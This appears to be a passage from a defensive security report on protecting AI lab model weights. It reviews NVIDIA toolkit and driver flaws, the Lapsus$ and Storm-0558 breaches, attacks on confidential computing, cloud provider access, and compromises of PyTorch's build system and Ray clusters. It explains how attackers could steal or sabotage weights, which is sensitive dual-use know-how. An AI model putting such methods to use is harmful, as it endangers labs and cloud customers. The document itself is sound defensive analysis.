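CVE-2025-23266 was simpler to exploit. The toolkit's privileged set-up program inherited some settings from the container image, so an attacker could choose settings that made the program load their own code. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, the researchers reported the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays people who demonstrate new attacks. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July.

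CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), which reproduces that bulletin, lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as vulnerable and 1.17.8 as the fix. Customers who could not update could turn off the faulty step. The 2024 flaw did not affect anyone who attached GPUs through a newer standard called the Container Device Interface. The 2025 flaw affected users of that method in every vulnerable version, and only those users in versions before 1.17.5. An operator who had switched methods to avoid the first flaw could therefore have become vulnerable to the second.

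There is little evidence about whether attackers used the vulnerability. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its assessment in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* entry, dated 18 July 2025, three days after the bulletin. That assessment would not show later attacks, or earlier ones that nobody had detected.

The toolkit has had other flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0135* entry describes one from January 2025, rated 7.6, that let a crafted container image modify a program on the host. NVIDIA's July 2025 bulletin announced a fix for another, rated 8.5, that two Huawei researchers had found. Labs should probably expect more.

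Wiz estimated that "over 35%" of cloud environments were exposed to the 2024 flaw, and The Hacker News (2025) reported Wiz's estimate of 37% for the 2025 flaw. Wiz doesn't explain in these reports what it counts as a cloud environment. If an environment is a customer's whole cloud account, one vulnerable machine might be enough to include it. The figures show that the toolkit is very common, but they don't give the share of GPU machines at risk, let alone the share at frontier labs. Wiz also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that finds vulnerable machines.

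### Do these flaws threaten a lab's own cluster?

Wiz considers the danger greatest at services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines. An attacker can rent space on such a machine and start a malicious container. If the container escapes its isolation, the attacker may reach the data and models of every other customer on the machine. A lab could be exposed if it rents part of a shared machine or stores weights with a service that runs customers' containers this way.

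A lab that runs only its own images on dedicated machines doesn't share them with other customers who might attack it. An attacker would first have to put harmful code into one of the lab's images, perhaps through a poisoned package or an employee's stolen login. If that image then ran as part of a training job, the code could read the job's weights without escaping from anything.

An escape would still help the attacker, because control of the host could give access to other jobs' data and keys, let the attacker switch off monitoring, and offer more ways to send data out. The flaws make an existing intrusion worse, so a lab has to fix them even if it trusts all its staff. The risk is higher on machines running software the lab does not fully trust, such as research code from the internet or programs its own models have written.

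Wiz recommends at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine. This limits what an intruder can reach from an ordinary container. It offers much less protection against a faulty or malicious driver, because NVIDIA's driver runs alongside the weights inside any virtual machine that has direct access to a GPU.

### What a malicious driver release could do

Part of a GPU driver runs in the host's kernel, so a malicious one would not need to escape from a container. The lab's own staff would install it, probably on every GPU machine, so the attacker would not need to smuggle in a container image. The driver could also carry a valid NVIDIA signature.

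Such a driver could copy weights from GPU memory, take keys from the host and hide its activity from security tools on the machine. If the lab limited outgoing traffic, the attacker might have to settle for keys or research code.

A malicious driver or CUDA library could also sabotage a training run by making some arithmetic slightly wrong. Staff might blame the result on bad luck or poorly chosen settings.

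A merely faulty release could also stop a cluster by crashing every machine that installed it. The lab could usually reinstall the previous driver and continue from a checkpoint. Damaged firmware could take much longer to fix, especially if staff had to repair each machine by hand.

NVIDIA's drivers go to a very large number of customers, some of whom inspect new versions closely, so an attacker who hid harmful code in them would want it to stay inactive except on a target's machines. That requires some knowledge of how those machines differ from everyone else's. Labs may also wait before installing an update, so the code might have to go unnoticed for weeks. Hiding the code in the open-source kernel driver would be riskier than in the closed-source user-space driver or the firmware.

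No attacker is publicly known to have distributed a malicious NVIDIA driver through the company's official channels. The toolkit flaws were accidental, and they provide little evidence about how well NVIDIA protects the systems that build and sign its software.

### The 2022 breach of NVIDIA

The evidence that attackers can get into NVIDIA itself is better. In February 2022, intruders stole employee credentials and proprietary information from the company and began publishing them, according to an NVIDIA statement in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. NVIDIA had found no evidence of ransomware.

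The intruders belonged to Lapsus$, a loose group that extorted large companies. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government inquiry, does not name NVIDIA in its account of this theft, but its footnotes cite news reports about the company. The thieves claimed to have taken one terabyte of data and released about 150 gigabytes. The stolen data included two code-signing certificates, which software makers use to prove that a program comes from them.

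Other people soon used the two leaked NVIDIA certificates to sign malware. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reported that Windows still loaded programs signed with them, although both had expired, and linked this to Windows' different treatment of certificates issued before 29 July 2015. The security company Sophos later found a malicious Windows driver signed with one of the leaked certificates.

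This was a serious failure, but it did not give the thieves control of NVIDIA's updates. A signature makes a file look genuine, but an attacker still has to deliver it to the victim. Linux servers do not use these Windows certificates to verify driver packages, so the stolen certificates would not have made a lab's cluster accept a false update. No public account shows that the intruders changed an NVIDIA release or took the keys that sign GPU firmware.

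Lapsus$'s demands suggest that the group could not change an NVIDIA release. It threatened to publish more data unless NVIDIA issued an update removing a limit on cryptocurrency mining. When that failed, it offered to sell a way around the limit for $1 million plus a share of the proceeds. If the group could have published a driver itself, it would have had less need to ask. This is weak evidence, though, because Lapsus$ often acted for attention and may not have looked very hard for the build systems.

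The attackers were also far less capable than a leading state. The Cyber Safety Review Board put Lapsus$ at eight to ten known members, found no sign of state backing, and noted that researchers had not seen the group use previously unknown software flaws. The group relied on methods such as using stolen passwords and tricking employees. A London jury found that two teenagers, aged 17 and 18 at the verdict, had committed offences against companies including NVIDIA (Bloomberg Law, *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks*, 2023). A state could have used many more people and been much more patient, and it would probably have kept the break-in secret.

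NVIDIA has presumably improved its security since 2022, and the breach doesn't show how easy it would be to get into its systems today. But the published data can't be withdrawn, and any intelligence service could have downloaded it and searched it for flaws or for details of how the company works.

### Flaws in the driver, firmware and GPU memory

The driver has many more recorded flaws than the toolkit, including the 98 in NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin. Some of those 98 may affect only Windows or only graphics features, so the total does not measure the risk to a training cluster.

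To exploit most driver flaws of this kind, an attacker must already be running a program on the machine. Containers give limited protection because the toolkit attaches device files to the container that let a GPU job communicate directly with the kernel driver. Harmful code inside a GPU container can therefore try to exploit a driver flaw without first exploiting one in the toolkit.

Memory chips can also have weaknesses. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, an attack in which a program reads some rows of GPU memory so intensively that bits in neighbouring rows change. On an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU, an attacker could ruin the accuracy of another user's image-recognition model by changing a single bit, without touching the model's files. NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs single-bit changes, and the researchers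 saw no changed bits on the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, so GPUHammer poses little direct threat to a lab that has its GPUs to itself.

Outsiders have published less about firmware. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs check firmware signatures, but this does not protect against accidental flaws in firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

The number of published flaws also depends on where researchers look. Wiz set out to learn whether customers who share a GPU could reach one another's models, and began by studying NVIDIA's kernel software. It put the GPU research aside after noticing how many opportunities the container toolkit offered. The toolkit may have a long record of flaws partly because it is open source and easier to attack than the layers beneath it.

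### Software for AMD, Google and Amazon chips

Other AI chips need the same kinds of software. AMD's kernel driver is part of Linux, and most of ROCm, its counterpart to CUDA, is open source, though the firmware is closed. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs that let one program read data another had left in the GPU's fast local memory. The researchers used it to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They did not find the flaw on NVIDIA's GPUs.

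Google publishes the source code of the compiler that prepares programs for its TPUs, but it distributes the library that operates the chips only in compiled form. Amazon publishes the source code of the kernel driver for Trainium but has kept parts of the software above it closed. Outside researchers have published far less about the security of either system than about NVIDIA's. Anyone can buy an NVIDIA card and take it apart, but researchers can generally only rent TPUs and Trainium chips, on machines where the owner controls the lower layers.

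A short list of known flaws is therefore poor evidence that TPU or Trainium software is safer. Google and Amazon may test their software thoroughly, and a general-purpose attack on it is less worthwhile because it has few users. But many outsiders examine NVIDIA's driver, while a lab that moves work to TPUs or Trainium depends mostly on the supplier's own checks, unless its contract lets it inspect the code.

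## What can a cloud provider, or someone inside it, see and change?

On an ordinary virtual machine, a cloud provider is technically able to read model weights from memory, change what the machine runs, or switch it off. A lab can reduce that access by renting whole servers or using processors that encrypt memory, but the provider can still stop the lab's work as long as the lab is renting. An intruder in the provider's systems or a dishonest employee would usually get only part of this power, and how much depends on how the provider designed its systems.

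### The parts that customers do not control

*The components of the Nitro System*, part of a security guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), distinguishes the data plane, which processes customers' requests, from the control plane, which manages customers' settings. When a lab's engineer requests a thousand machines, the control plane checks the engineer's permissions, picks the servers and starts them. It also attaches storage and records who may read it. An intruder with enough control over it could grant themselves access to a lab's stored checkpoints without needing access to the GPUs.

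The hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on its server. In its Nitro servers, AWS has moved much of the hypervisor's work, such as networking and storage, onto separate cards, so the hypervisor is much smaller.

Someone with access to a server's management controller can restart the machine remotely, which only interrupts work. But on many servers they can also use the controller to install firmware, and altered firmware could expose memory the next time the server starts.

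Providers usually encrypt stored files, but they often also run the service that holds the keys. Someone who could read the files and use those keys would have a usable copy of the model. A lab can encrypt its checkpoints with its own keys before storing them, but its training machines then need those keys in memory, where a hypervisor might read them.

| Part of the cloud | Could it expose weights? | Could it interrupt work? |
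|---|---|---|
| Control plane | Yes, by granting access to stored checkpoints | Yes, across a whole account |
| Hypervisor | Yes, unless the processor encrypts memory | Yes, on that server |
| Management controller | Indirectly, through altered firmware | Yes, on that server |
| Storage-key service | Yes, combined with access to the files | Yes, by withholding or deleting keys |
| Data-centre technicians | Possibly, with special equipment | Yes |
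| Power, cooling and capacity systems | No | Yes, possibly for a whole site |

Deleting encryption keys could do more lasting damage than cutting the power, because a lab without another copy of its checkpoints would lose them permanently.

### Virtual machines, whole servers and a lab's own site

A lab that rents a whole server (a "bare-metal" machine) runs its own operating system directly on the hardware, with no provider hypervisor beneath it to read its memory. However, AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that a separate Nitro controller still manages the server's main board through a private connection. The provider can therefore start, stop and reset the server. The provider's control plane also governs the lab's account and any storage rented with the machine.

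A lab with its own data centre can run all of these systems itself and keep them off the internet. The cloud provider's staff then have no access, but the lab needs its own administrators and technicians, who could also be bribed or deceived. It still buys server boards and firmware from outside companies. A lab new to running data centres might run them less well than Amazon or Google would. When another company runs a site for a single lab, the lab doesn't share machines with other customers but still has to trust the operator.

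The US standards agency NIST published draft guidance on AI data centres in 2026. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, the draft treats operators, tenants and model owners as jointly responsible for security in shared data centres, but emphasises the operators' duties more. The draft also warns that labs training one model across several sites may depend on public network infrastructure, where attackers could intercept the traffic. Labs would face that risk even if they owned every site, though encrypting the links would reduce it.

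### The Microsoft key that opened mailboxes around the world

A state has already used one cloud provider's secret to reach many of its customers. In May 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that investigators link to China, began reading email that Microsoft hosted. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a small signed file that proves they have logged in. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign these tokens, so it could forge them without knowing anyone's password. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021, but it replaced such keys by hand and stopped doing so that year after the process caused a large outage. It had no automatic warning that an old key was still active.

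The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, checked tokens meant that it also worked for organisations' accounts. The group could therefore open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

Storm-0558 used this access to read mail at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets selectively to lower the risk of detection, so the number of victims is a poor guide to how many it could have reached. The board also found that the key could have opened other Microsoft cloud applications, and some outside applications that relied on Microsoft's logins.

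Microsoft learned of the intrusion on 16 June from the State Department, whose analysts had written their own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft took another ten days to discover that the tokens were forged. Victims without the premium licence could not get the older logs, so the Commerce Department, for example, could not fully assess what it had lost.

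Nobody has publicly explained how the group got the key. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses. In September 2023 it wrote that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. It never found a dump containing the key, but it did not correct the statement until March 2024. Storm-0558 had entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the compromised device of an engineer from a company Microsoft had bought. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the key theft but has no direct evidence. The board could not rule out that the group had taken other keys.

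This is strong evidence that a state can reach many organisations through one provider, without breaking into any of them first. But Storm-0558 was reading email, and the board's account does not mention model weights or training clusters. Stolen email could be enough to reveal research ideas. A forged login to a control plane could be much more damaging to a lab, because it might give access to stored checkpoints, though copying the weights out would still be difficult.

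Other clouds may be less exposed to this kind of theft. The board found that Google recorded many of the tokens it issued, so it can reject a forged token that is not in its records. Amazon and Oracle used separate keys for individual customers or their users, so a thief with one key would reach far fewer accounts. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

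An earlier espionage campaign, which *Broken trust* (Herr, Loomis and colleagues, 2021) calls Sunburst, also exploited login systems. In 2019 and 2020, intruders entered more than 100 organisations, many of them through a malicious release from the software company SolarWinds. In nearly every case they then abused Microsoft's identity products to reach the victims' cloud email. CISA estimated that up to 30 percent of the compromises did not involve SolarWinds' software.

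### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is hardware protection against a machine's operator. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. A lab could use either to protect its weights in four steps.

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a temporary key that the hypervisor can't read. It also blocks the hypervisor from changing that memory. AMD's processors do this with a table recording which virtual machine owns each page of memory.
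2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor measures it by computing a cryptographic hash of its initial contents.
3. The processor signs a report containing this measurement, and the lab checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates. This check is called attestation. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs produce a similar report about their own firmware and settings.
4. The lab's key service compares the reports with a list of approved versions. If they match, it releases the key that decrypts the weights. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's explanation, contrasts this with ordinary Kubernetes, where the service handing out secrets trusts the cluster's control plane to identify the program asking for them.

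If everything works, someone who controls the hypervisor sees only encrypted memory, and an altered virtual machine never receives the key. The provider can still switch the machine off. The measurement shows only that the machine started with approved software, so a poisoned version of PyTorch will pass if the lab has approved it.

The lab has to trust other companies instead. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for proving facts about how someone trained or ran a model, makes typical assumptions. It allows for an attacker who controls the host machine, but it excludes physical attacks and assumes that Intel's processor and TDX software and NVIDIA's H100 hardware work correctly. A lab that rents from three clouds might use Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in all of them, so one failure at a chipmaker could weaken its protection in all three. An attacker who stole a chipmaker's root signing key might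 be able to make fake machines look genuine. If the lab lets the cloud provider check the attestation reports, it also has to trust the provider.

### Attacks that require touching the machine

Researchers have shown that these protections are weak against someone who can open the server. Most of their attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

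Intel's and AMD's server processors encrypt memory deterministically. In simplified form:

C = E(K, A, D)

Here D is the data, A is its address in memory, K is the secret key, and C is the encrypted result sent to the memory module. Writing the same data to the same address always produces the same C. An eavesdropper who knows some of the data can gradually build a dictionary of encrypted values, then use it to recognise secrets without learning K.

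Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did this in *TEE.fail* with equipment costing less than $1,000, much of it second-hand. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, then used it to sign forged reports. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. A customer checking the reports would have believed a job was running on protected hardware when it had no protection. The attack also affected newer AMD processors.

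An attacker could forge a report without access to the lab's own servers by buying a similar server and extracting its key. They could then try to pass this machine off as an approved one to the lab's key service. A lab can largely prevent this by releasing keys only to a list of processors it knows are in a secure building. Chuang and colleagues recommend such lists, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to prove which data centre a confidential virtual machine is running in.

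A newer attack interferes with memory traffic instead of observing it. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues built an interposer that makes the memory module silently discard selected writes. The processor then decrypts old data and treats it as current, because the encryption does not record how recent the data is. On Intel's TDX, they used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. The device runs at full memory speed and takes minutes to install. The attacker also needs control of the server's software, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). A dishonest technician would therefore probably need help from someone with access to the hypervisor.

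The chipmakers do not see physical attacks as their problem to fix. Intel's October announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), confirmed that the company's protections still do not cover such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gave the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so a real fix requires new chips.

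*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that a guarded data centre makes it harder to install an interposer. That should reassure a lab worried about outsiders, but much less so one worried about the provider's own staff, who work inside the building. Reading weights directly from a GPU's memory would be harder than using an interposer. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* excludes these attacks from its analysis because the memory sits in the same package as the processor, and opening the package would probably destroy the chip.

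### Attacks that need only software

Flaws that need no physical access are more useful to a state working remotely. *Mior* (2026) describes one in AMD's SEV-SNP. During start-up, AMD's security processor should set up the table that protects each virtual machine's memory. The researchers redirected the processor's reads and writes to a device they controlled, so the set-up appeared to succeed even though the table was never initialised. A malicious hypervisor could then read and change protected memory, or forge attestation reports.

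*SKYFALL* describes another software attack on AMD processors, which recovers data that a protected virtual machine has left in the cache. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a way to extract the secret that AMD's older Milan processors use to derive their attestation keys. Updates can fix many such flaws, but not the weakness in memory encryption. The updates must also reach every server, and a key stolen before the update may remain useful afterward.

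The connection to an attested machine can also be insecure. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led research showing that an attacker could make a customer verify a genuine protected server but encrypt data for a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection all failed to prevent this. The affected products included the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

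Despite these attacks, confidential computing still makes memory harder to read. Someone who controls the hypervisor can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory directly, but with confidential computing they need an exploitable flaw or an accomplice who can physically tamper with the server. A state could probably obtain either, so a lab aiming for SL5 should not rely on encrypted memory alone.

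### Designs that shut out the provider's staff

AWS has tried to solve the problem by removing its employees' access altogether. It says that nobody can log in to a Nitro server or read a customer's memory or encrypted storage. Staff can maintain servers only through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. AWS (2026) has also written these restrictions into its service terms.

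AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to check seven claims about the APIs and security of its Nitro System. In the resulting report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, Redford and Kuan (2023) concluded that the design supported all seven. They judged that a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure, and noted that quotas limit how many systems one person can affect.

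The review is weaker evidence than this result suggests. Redford and Kuan relied mostly on AWS documents and interviews with AWS engineers, and did no practical testing. They did not assess the hypervisor, the software on the Nitro cards, the general control services or physical security. They wrote that they could not confirm the working system matched its design.

AWS has since produced stronger evidence about one component, a small part of the hypervisor that keeps virtual machines separate. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes AWS's mathematical proofs that nobody without authorisation can read or change a virtual machine's private data through the commands that start, run and shut down virtual machines. The proofs assume that the hardware and compiler work correctly, and the component is available only on servers with Amazon's Graviton5 processor. AWS plans to let third parties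 inspect the code and proofs. Even a perfect hypervisor would not stop an intruder with a forged login from requesting a lab's files through the control plane.

Physical access has had the least outside scrutiny. Redford and Kuan excluded it, Intel and AMD leave it to whoever runs the data centre, and NIST has left buildings and personnel to a separate project. There is little published evidence of how well providers supervise the technicians who can open their servers, so a lab that rents its machines would have to negotiate the right to inspect this itself.

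## How far do PyTorch, Kubernetes, Slurm and Ray reach into a training cluster?

A malicious version of PyTorch could copy or alter a model's weights directly. An attacker who controls Kubernetes, Slurm or Ray can run code on all the machines that software manages. All four are open source, so a lab can compile its own copies, which protects it from a tampered download but not from malicious code in the source.

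### What each one does during a training run

A framework repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. It loads some training data, runs the model on it, measures the error and adjusts every weight to make the error smaller. In its simplest form, the adjustment is:

w_new = w_old − η × g

Here w is a weight, g is its gradient (how quickly the error rises as the weight increases), and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The GPUs combine their gradients before each step.

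A malicious framework could sabotage the model by making g slightly wrong. An attacker inside PyTorch also would not have to work out what the numbers mean, as an attacker inside the driver would. The driver handles blocks of memory, while PyTorch keeps each group of weights under a name that shows where it belongs in the model. The same applies to JAX.

An orchestrator does most of its work before the cycle begins. When a researcher submits a job, Kubernetes picks machines with free GPUs, and its agent on each machine starts the containers and gives them the passwords and keys they need. Kubernetes keeps these secrets in a central database, unencrypted unless the operator changes the default. In early 2026, months before the October attack on LiteLLM, attackers used a malicious release of the same tool to steal Kubernetes secrets and cloud credentials, as Cesarano and Monperrus note.

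Slurm also runs an agent on each machine, but it normally starts a job under the researcher's own account. By default it passes the job the researcher's environment variables, where keys are commonly kept.

Ray spreads one Python program over many machines. It often runs on top of Kubernetes or Slurm, and it suits reinforcement learning, in which some machines generate answers while others train on them.

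| Component | Power over one machine | Reach across the cluster | Route to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's kernel driver | Complete | Only its own machine, but operators usually install it on all of them | Reads them from memory |
| PyTorch or JAX | That of the job | Every machine running the job | Already handles them |
| Kubernetes or Slurm | Usually complete, through the agent | Every machine it manages | Starts a program that can read memory or checkpoints |
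| Ray | That of the account running it | Every machine in the Ray cluster | Runs code beside the training program |

An attacker who controls Kubernetes or Slurm can usually do as much as one who has installed a malicious kernel driver, and can do it across the whole cluster at once. The driver's main advantage is that it is harder to detect, because new jobs and containers leave records that a lab can monitor. However, an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete those records.

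### Who runs the projects?

Meta created PyTorch and handed it to the non-profit Linux Foundation in 2022. The PyTorch Foundation was set up within the Linux Foundation, and its charter makes it responsible for raising and spending money. Its first governing board had representatives from AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, according to Meta AI, but the project's maintainers kept control of releases and technical direction. Maintainers look after individual parts of the code, core maintainers supervise them, and a lead core maintainer decides what they leave unresolved. The lead core maintainer in June 2026 was Alban Desmaison, according to PyTorch (2026).

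Paying for a board seat does not give a company permission to change the code. For a security team, the list of people who can approve changes or publish releases therefore matters more than the list of sponsors.

Google started JAX and Kubernetes. Its employees still lead JAX, but Kubernetes now belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another part of the Linux Foundation, and has maintainers from many companies.

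Ray's main developer is the company Anyscale. Ray became a PyTorch Foundation project in October 2025 (Linux Foundation, *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, 2025). *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* (Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica, 2025) lists xAI among the companies presenting their use of Ray that year, but does not describe what xAI used it for.

### Does NVIDIA's purchase of SchedMD concentrate trust?

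NVIDIA announced in December 2025 that it had acquired SchedMD, the leading developer of Slurm, and promised to keep Slurm open source and vendor-neutral. It said that developers of foundation models use Slurm for training and that more than half of the world's top 100 supercomputers run it. heise online's *Nvidia acquires open-source provider SchedMD* reports that SchedMD had about 40 employees and made its money from engineering and support.

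NVIDIA's purchase of the company behind Slurm means that a lab running Slurm on NVIDIA GPUs has one fewer company to trust. NVIDIA gains little power over that lab's machines, because its driver already had full control of them. The change is larger for a lab that runs Slurm on AMD GPUs. That lab may have chosen AMD partly to avoid depending on NVIDIA, which now employs Slurm's main developers.

The purchase makes NVIDIA a better target, because an intruder with wide access to the company might now be able to tamper with Slurm as well as drivers, firmware and communication libraries. But a state would probably have found the 40-person company it bought easier to break into than NVIDIA, which can spend far more on security. Whether Slurm is safer now depends largely on how well NVIDIA separates the systems and staff that build it from those that build its other products, which NVIDIA's announcement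 did not cover.

Slurm's GPL licence limits NVIDIA's control over it by letting anyone inspect the code, change it and distribute their own version. But most of the people who know Slurm best now work for NVIDIA, so an independent version would need new experts.

### The weakness in PyTorch's build system

In 2023 the security researchers Adnan Khan and John Stawinski broke into the system that tests and publishes PyTorch, then reported how they did it. They made the details public in January 2024.

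PyTorch ran some of its tests on its own machines instead of GitHub's, and required manual approval only for code from first-time contributors. Researchers got a typo fix accepted, after which the test machines ran their code without approval. These machines did not reset between jobs, so the researchers could stay on them and collect other jobs' credentials.

SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks* reports that some of these credentials gave access to more than 93 of PyTorch's code repositories. The researchers could have replaced release files on GitHub, uploaded releases to PyTorch's Amazon storage and put harmful code into packages that PyTorch depends on. They thought they could probably also have changed PyTorch's main source code by using one automated account to propose a change and another to approve it, but they did not try. To prove their access, they added Stawinski's name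 to the title of a release. They did no harm. In December 2022, however, attackers stole private keys from users of PyTorch's "nightly" test version, as Ducklin describes in *PyTorch machine learning toolkit pwned from Christmas to New Year*.

It is less clear that a malicious file would have reached a lab. The researchers could write to the Amazon storage but did not know who downloaded from it. Many users also get PyTorch from Python's package registry instead of GitHub. A change to the main source code would have spread further, because later releases would have included it, but more people could have noticed it.

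The repair was slow. Khan and Stawinski reported the problem to Meta on 9 August 2023. In October Meta told them it considered the problem mitigated, but they disagreed. Meta paid them $5,000 in December, plus 10 percent for the delay. Their report was at least the second warning, because another researcher, Marcus Young, had run code on one of PyTorch's test machines earlier in 2023 and received $10,000 for reporting it.

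The researchers wanted PyTorch to manually approve every test of an outsider's code. PyTorch initially chose other controls, but its *Security Policy* now requires approval for anyone who isn't a member of the project. The policy also sets stricter rules for releases. PyTorch builds them from scratch on temporary cloud machines, so an intruder can't wait on a machine for the next release or tamper with files saved from an earlier build. It keeps the credentials for publishing releases out of GitHub, so publishing takes an extra manual step. It no longer publishes compiled files on GitHub's release pages, where anyone with write access could replace them.

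These rules block the main routes that Khan and Stawinski found to the compiled releases. PyTorch still reuses some test machines between jobs, but its policy is to keep valuable secrets off them. PyTorch also readily gives regular contributors write access, though they can't change the main code directly. An automated account first checks that the right people have reviewed each change, so the safety of the source code depends on how good those reviews are.

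### The attacks on exposed Ray clusters

Criminals have attacked Ray clusters by submitting jobs to them, as ordinary users do. Until recently Ray had no way to check who was submitting a job, so anyone who could connect to its job service could run code on the cluster. Some operators had left that service open to the internet.

The security company Oligo disclosed the first known campaign, which it named ShadowRay, in March 2024. It had seen the attacks begin in late 2023. The intruders mined cryptocurrency and stole secrets and data from AI jobs in progress. Ray can also give an attacker powerful cloud credentials when it runs in a cloud, according to the security company Bishop Fox, quoted in Dark Reading's *Critical Vulns Found in Ray Open Source Framework for AI/ML Workloads*.

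*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a larger campaign by different attackers, which Oligo found in November 2025. Once inside a cluster, the attackers used Ray's scheduling to start their program on every working machine, so they did not have to break into each one separately. They looked for clusters with NVIDIA GPUs, particularly A100s. On one such cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while a hidden program was mining cryptocurrency on them. The attackers also limited their CPU use to about 60 percent to avoid notice.

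Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first investigation. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo had confirmed only a portion of the servers as vulnerable or compromised. The company sells protection against such attacks.

Oligo did not name any frontier lab as a victim, and a lab's training cluster should not be reachable from the internet. But a state attacker might get into a lab's network another way, such as through an engineer's laptop. If Ray accepted jobs from anywhere on that network, the attacker could reach every machine in the Ray cluster from that laptop without exploiting another software flaw.

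### Is the missing login a flaw in Ray?

Bishop Fox (2023) reported Ray's lack of authentication as a vulnerability. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10 but marks it as disputed.

Anyscale argues that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send. The company wrote in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray's lack of authentication was not a vulnerability, "or even a bug", because operators must keep untrusted machines away from the cluster. It also worried that users would rely too much on a login and neglect to isolate their networks. PyTorch's tools for training across several machines accept work from anyone on the network and send messages unencrypted, for the sake of speed. The PyTorch project does not count this as a vulnerability either.

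Lumelsky and Elbaz object that many users ignore the warning. The dispute also left defenders without a corrected version to install for years. A security team that found the problem had to solve it by changing its network.

The CVE programme has not fully settled whether Ray's lack of authentication by default is a vulnerability. In December 2025 it rejected a second entry on the grounds that the behaviour was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's security model, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025). The original entry remains in the CVE catalogue.

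In Ray 2.52.0, released in November 2025, Anyscale added an option for operators to require a token, a shared secret that works like a password. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns this requirement on by default for clusters on a single computer, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters.

Anyscale was right that a login can't replace network isolation. All machines in a cluster share one token, which never expires, so an intruder who steals it from one machine can send jobs to the rest. Ray's *Security* page also says that Ray does not isolate jobs from one another, and recommends separate clusters for work that must stay apart. But the number of exposed servers is a strong argument for making the safer setting the default. Whether or not the behaviour counts as a flaw, a lab needs both the token and an isolated network.

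A separate, undisputed Ray vulnerability let a malicious web page make Ray run commands on a developer's computer if the developer visited the page in Firefox or Safari (Saglam, 2026, *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*). Anyscale fixed it in Ray 2.52.0. In August 2026 CISA confirmed that attackers were using it and gave federal agencies three days to update. Because the victim's Ray service did not have to be exposed to the internet, this kind of flaw is a more plausible way into a well-run lab than ShadowRay was.

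### What changes when a lab builds its own copy?

A lab can download PyTorch's source code and compile it on its own machines. It can also maintain a private fork, a copy that its engineers change and update separately from the public project. How much either step protects the lab depends on where the attacker inserts the harmful code.

| Problem | Lab installs the official compiled release | Lab compiles the official source | Lab maintains a private fork |
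|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the compiled file | Exposed | Not exposed | Not exposed |
| Someone compromises the project's build machines | Exposed | Not exposed, if only the build output changes | Not exposed, if only the build output changes |
| Someone adds harmful code to the source | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed once the lab copies that change |
| Someone poisons a package that PyTorch needs | Exposed | Exposed, unless the lab checks that package too | Exposed, unless the lab checks that package too |
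| The project fixes an accidental flaw | Safe after updating | Safe after rebuilding | Safe only after engineers copy the fix |

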